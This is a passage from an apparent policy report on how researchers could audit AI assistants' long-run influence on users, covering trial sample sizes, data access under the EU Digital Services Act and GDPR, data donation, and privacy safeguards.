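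Model withdrawals are the hardest of these events to interpret. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users said they had lost a companion or a substitute for therapy, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats the switch as a natural experiment, but it covers only the first 48 hours. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) uses Replika's sudden removal of erotic role-play as a natural experiment to study whether users mourned and their mental health suffered. Replika made the change worldwide, so there were no unaffected Replika users for comparison.

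Such reactions are good evidence that some people had become attached, but not that the attachment had harmed them. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. Comparing them with free users would again require an auditor to assume parallel trends, because paying users probably use ChatGPT more and care more about which model they get.

### How many people a trial needs

Even a well-designed trial can miss a small effect. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power, which means that if the effect is real, the study will detect it four times out of five. For two equal groups and an effect of d standard deviations, the number needed is:

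people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Because d is squared, detecting an effect one-third as large requires nine times as many people.

Measuring the outcome before the trial reduces these numbers. If the first score predicts much of the final one, researchers can remove that part of the variation and detect a smaller effect in what remains. When the two scores have a correlation of r, the required number falls to:

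people per group = (15.7 / d²) × (1 − r²)

The table applies this to the effect that Zhao and colleagues planned to detect, the effect they found on loneliness, and the effect of covert persuasion about basic income. The last column shows the numbers needed if the correlation were 0.877, which was the coefficient linking loneliness at the start and end of the trial by Fang and colleagues.

| Effect | No baseline | Correlation of 0.7 | Correlation of 0.877 |
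|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 SD | 174 per group | 89 | 40 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 800 | 360 |
| 0.034 SD | 13,600 | 6,900 | 3,100 |

The correlation between baseline and final measurements will usually be lower over a year than over four weeks, so a baseline helps less in a long trial. A weak encouragement greatly increases the number of participants needed. If a free subscription changes the behaviour of only one person in four, an effect of 0.1 SD on those people becomes 0.025 SD across the whole group, and the trial needs 16 times as many participants, or about 25,000 per group without a baseline.

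Testing whether some users are more vulnerable than others also requires a large sample. If half of the participants are lonely, detecting a 0.1 SD difference between the assistant's effect on them and its effect on the other participants takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of 0.1 SD, or nearly 6,300 per group.

All these figures are for people who finish. If a trial retained 37 per cent of its participants, as Zhang and colleagues did, it would have to enrol about 4,230 people per group to finish with 1,570. The extra recruits would make the estimate more precise but would not correct any bias from dropout.

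## Who can obtain the data an audit needs

Anyone with enough money can recruit a few thousand people and survey them for a year. But an auditor also needs records of what assistants wrote to those people during that year, and the companies that run the assistants hold most of them. Those companies know little about users' lives outside the chat.

| What the audit needs | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Each person's dated conversations | The company; users can usually export their own |
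| The model version, hidden instructions and settings behind each reply | The company; users see little beyond the model's name |
| What the assistant has stored in its memory about the person | The company; users may see an incomplete list |
| Results of internal experiments | The company only |
| Beliefs, loneliness, friendships and health | The user, and perhaps family or a doctor |

An audit of influence has to join the company's records to what users report about their lives, person by person.

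### What EU law offers

The broadest legal route is Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. It covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers can ask a designated company directly for publicly accessible data. For non-public data, they must apply to a national regulator, belong to a research organization, show that they are independent of commercial interests, and promise to publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. Conversations with an assistant are mostly private, so an auditor would need to apply through a regulator.

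The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, so researchers cannot yet use the Act to obtain ChatGPT's records. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists no later designation as of October, and ChatGPT appears to be the only assistant that the Act covers in its own right.

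Researchers may not be able to demand access to ordinary conversations. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Snapchat is a less encouraging precedent, because the Commission designated it for its social network and not for its messaging. The Commission's statement on ChatGPT gives some support to the wider reading, since it describes a "hybrid service" and lists users' mental well-being among the risks. A man might tell ChatGPT about his loneliness every night without triggering a web search, and if the designation covers only search, researchers auditing ChatGPT's influence on him could not demand those conversations.

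The Commission has also indicated that the DSA could apply to large AI models built into a service that is already designated, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. That might cover Grok within X, or Gemini within Google Search. A separate product such as Claude is not covered unless it reaches the threshold and the Commission designates it.

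If the law applies to chat, it could give auditors much of what they need. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), give examples of data that researchers can request. These include individual users' exposure and engagement histories, the data a company uses to personalize recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a feature to different groups of users. Commercial sensitivity does not automatically justify refusing a request, but the regulator may respond to it by requiring tighter security.

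The right covers only data that exist. A company can object that it does not have the data researchers want, and researchers cannot use the procedure to order a new experiment. For example, if OpenAI has never switched memory off for a random group of users, an auditor cannot obtain the results of that experiment. Auditors would also have to survey people separately. They could recruit a panel first and then request the records of members who agree.

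The procedure is slow compared with the rate at which companies replace models. The regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application, and can take longer if it gives reasons. A company that loses a dispute over the request then has 5 working days to ask for mediation, which must begin within another 20 and finish within 40:

80 + 5 + 20 + 40 = 145 working days

That is nearly seven months, before adding the time that the company and the regulator spend on the dispute itself.

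### The first applications

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications for non-public data by 19 May 2026, most of them about social media, and were still assessing them. According to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), the social scientist Katrin Weller told a conference in September that regulators had still not approved any. This conflicts with Vermeulen and Lemoine, who had written twelve days earlier that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to study Google's AI summaries. AlgorithmWatch itself had announced only that it had requested access.

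Experience with the procedure does not guarantee success. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is a team's account of applying for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the first possible day. Two team members had taken part in a pilot of the process, but in February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven criteria, including proof of the researchers' status, their independence and their data security. The team could presumably supply better documents, but a new application could take another 80 working days. The same regulator will handle requests for ChatGPT's data.

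Researchers also have to guess what a company records. Companies must publish data catalogues to help with this, but Weller described the existing ones as superficial. The yearly risk assessments that the DSA also requires may be more useful. In the 2026 reports, Google added unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its list of risks (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Under the Commission's rules, the catalogues should include data related to the risks a company has identified, so an auditor could reasonably ask Google how it measures this risk.

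The Commission has been willing to enforce the simpler right to public data. It has fined X, and in October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access. A Berlin court has also confirmed that researchers can sue over public data in the country where they are based, according to Tech Policy Press' *How researchers won a legal fight to access X's data*. Fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover give companies a strong reason to comply eventually, but a researcher whose panel has already started may not be able to wait.

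### Asking users for their own records

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies of any size that handle the personal data of people in the EU, so it applies to assistants that the Commission has not designated. Under Article 15, people can demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Article 20 lets them receive a machine-readable copy of the data they have provided. The company normally has a month to respond. People can then give the file to researchers, who call this data donation.

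Karnam and colleagues relied on these rights, while Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used ChatGPT's export function outside the EU. Donated histories are especially useful because they can begin years before the study does. A researcher who recruits someone today can examine that person's first conversations with an assistant, but it is too late to ask what they believed at the time.

Donated files can also have gaps that are hard to spot. Mosnar and colleagues noticed the missing likes and follows in their TikTok records only because they knew what their puppet accounts had done. A person who donates three years of conversations could not check for gaps so easily. Individual requests also won't produce the overall results of a company's experiments, because those are not one person's data.

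American state laws offer auditors much less. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It mainly covers catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, rather than gradual changes in users. The state's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, is more relevant. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators to report annually, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users were in distress or because the chatbot had become better at recognizing distress. Neither law gives researchers access to conversations.

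### Collecting data without the company's help

A browser extension can record an assistant's replies as the user sees them, which avoids the differences between the API and the website that Kirgis and colleagues found. It can also enforce the conditions of an experiment, as in the ChatGPT deactivation trial. The extension that Zhao and colleagues used could detect messages sent from a phone because it read the list of recent conversations that ChatGPT sends to the browser, which covers every device on an account. But the researchers had to exclude people who did not use Chrome as their main browser, and a redesign of the website could disable such an extension halfway through a study.

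At the end of their study, Zhao and colleagues asked participants to share their ChatGPT usage metadata, such as the number of messages sent and time spent. Of the 442 people who answered the follow-up survey, 326 (74 per cent) agreed. The rate was almost identical in the two groups, but because some people had already dropped out, the records cover 56 per cent of those originally assigned to give up AI for two weeks and 48 per cent of the control group. The participants had also installed the researchers' software and been paid. People without that connection to the researchers would probably share less, and many people who don't mind revealing how often they use ChatGPT would not want anyone to read what they wrote.

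The trial was fairly cheap. Paying every participant the maximum, including $22.25 for the surveys, would have cost about $40,000, not counting recruitment fees or the cost of screening 7,900 people.

Researchers who build their own assistant can record every conversation and control the model, its instructions and its memory. Velez and colleagues did this for their trial of covert persuasion, but fewer than one in a thousand of the voters they emailed enrolled. Paying all the participants for the eight-week trial would cost up to about $101,000, on top of building and running the product. Participants can also keep using ChatGPT, and the researchers cannot see those conversations. Researchers can therefore use a purpose-built assistant to test the effects of a given instruction or feature, but not to measure how years of using ChatGPT have already affected someone.

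Public chat collections such as WildChat cost researchers almost nothing and are useful for developing classifiers and choosing test questions. They are a poor source for studying long-run influence because researchers cannot reliably follow one person through them or ask that person anything.

Automated accounts avoid the privacy problem because no real person is involved, but they may break the company's rules. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, forbid users from extracting output automatically. A company can close the accounts, as TikTok did with some of the automated accounts that Mosnar and colleagues ran. Closures especially damage tests of memory, since an account with a year of conversations takes a long time to replace. Auditors could ask the company for permission, but it would then know which accounts were tests and could treat them differently. A general exemption for research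 that didn't require auditors to identify accounts in advance would be better.

### Research by the companies themselves

Only the company that runs an assistant can see every conversation, know which model wrote each reply and randomly change a feature for millions of people. A company with a billion users could detect an effect as small as that of the covert argument about basic income by experimenting on a tiny fraction of them. It could also find harms too rare for an academic trial to detect.

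Companies have supported some research with unflattering results, including the study of disempowerment by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and the deactivation trial that OpenAI helped to fund. Critics can reply that outsiders don't know what the companies decided not to study or publish. Selective publication can mislead even if every published figure is correct. Suppose a feature makes people lonelier by 0.1 standard deviations (SD), and a company tests it in many experiments, each with a standard error of 0.05 SD, which is roughly how far chance typically moves the estimate. Only estimates above 0.098 SD (1.96 × 0.05) are statistically significant. If the company publishes only the experiments that find no significant harm, about half of them will qualify, and their average estimate will be about 0.06 SD, little more than half the real effect.

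Companies could largely prevent this by publicly registering each experiment before it starts and committing to publish the result. The DSA may also help, since researchers can request the results of A/B tests that a company never published. But neither would make a company study a question it preferred to avoid. Michael Wagner criticized Meta's 2020 election project over who set the agenda, not over blocked results. To get such questions studied, outsiders would need a say in which experiments a company runs.

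### How long access has lasted

Social media researchers often depended on tools that the companies provided voluntarily. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its research API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Boutopoulou is also the lead author of a report by a British taskforce on access to such data. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener 2026) says the taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers.

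Legal rights have not restored easy access either. In the first year of the DSA's right to public data, researchers met inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor-quality data, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre. But a company cannot withdraw a legal right when its owner or strategy changes. The regulator's formal request also sets the dates when access begins and ends, so a research team can plan around them.

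The Meta partnership produced experiments that outsiders could not have run, but it covered only one election, and papers from it were still appearing in 2026. At that pace, a study of today's assistants would come out when few people still used the models it tested.

This history is a reason to be cautious about making a long panel study depend on one company's goodwill. An auditor who relies on an API or a partnership could lose access in the eighth month of a twelve-month study, too late to start again. Asking participants to donate their histories at regular intervals would at least preserve what they had written up to that point.

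### Keeping conversations private

Companies have often objected that researchers might mishandle sensitive data. Weller answered that the same platforms regularly sell such data. The objection is more serious for assistants than for video sites. A woman's viewing history might suggest that she is worried about alcohol, while her conversations with an assistant might contain her sister's name, how much her sister drinks and what her sister did at a family wedding. The woman can agree to share this with a researcher, but her sister has not agreed. Deleting the names would not be enough, because a few details about a job, a town and an illness can identify someone.

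One solution is a secure processing environment, where researchers analyse the data without taking a copy away. Under the Commission's rules, a regulator can require one. The operator, which can be the company or a third party, must give each researcher a separate login, keep records of access and provide enough computing power. A third party seems preferable for an audit of influence, since a company that runs the environment may be able to work out what the researchers are looking for before they publish.

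Researchers can also have a model classify conversations so that no person reads them, as Phang and colleagues did with millions of conversations. But then nobody can check the classifier for mistakes, which Moore and colleagues did by reading the messages that a model had flagged as violent. A reasonable compromise would be to classify everyone's conversations automatically, have people read a sample from volunteers, and use the error rates from that sample to correct the totals. The correction would be reliable only if the volunteers wrote much as everyone else does.

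Publishing only totals protects users' privacy, but it can hide rare, serious harms. Some systems add random noise to each total so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is included. Noise with a standard deviation of 14 people would barely affect a count of 5,000 users who confide in an assistant, but it would make a count of ten users who developed delusions almost meaningless. To study harms this rare, researchers would need access to individual records in a secure environment.

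Finally, an independent auditor could examine everything and publish only the conclusions. The DSA already requires designated companies to undergo independent audits, and the results suggest that auditors can be critical. Pornhub, for example, refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would drive people to less safe sites. Scott and Jahangir report that its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. But these audits assess whether companies meet their legal duties, so OpenAI could pass one even if nobody had measured whether ChatGPT changes its users.
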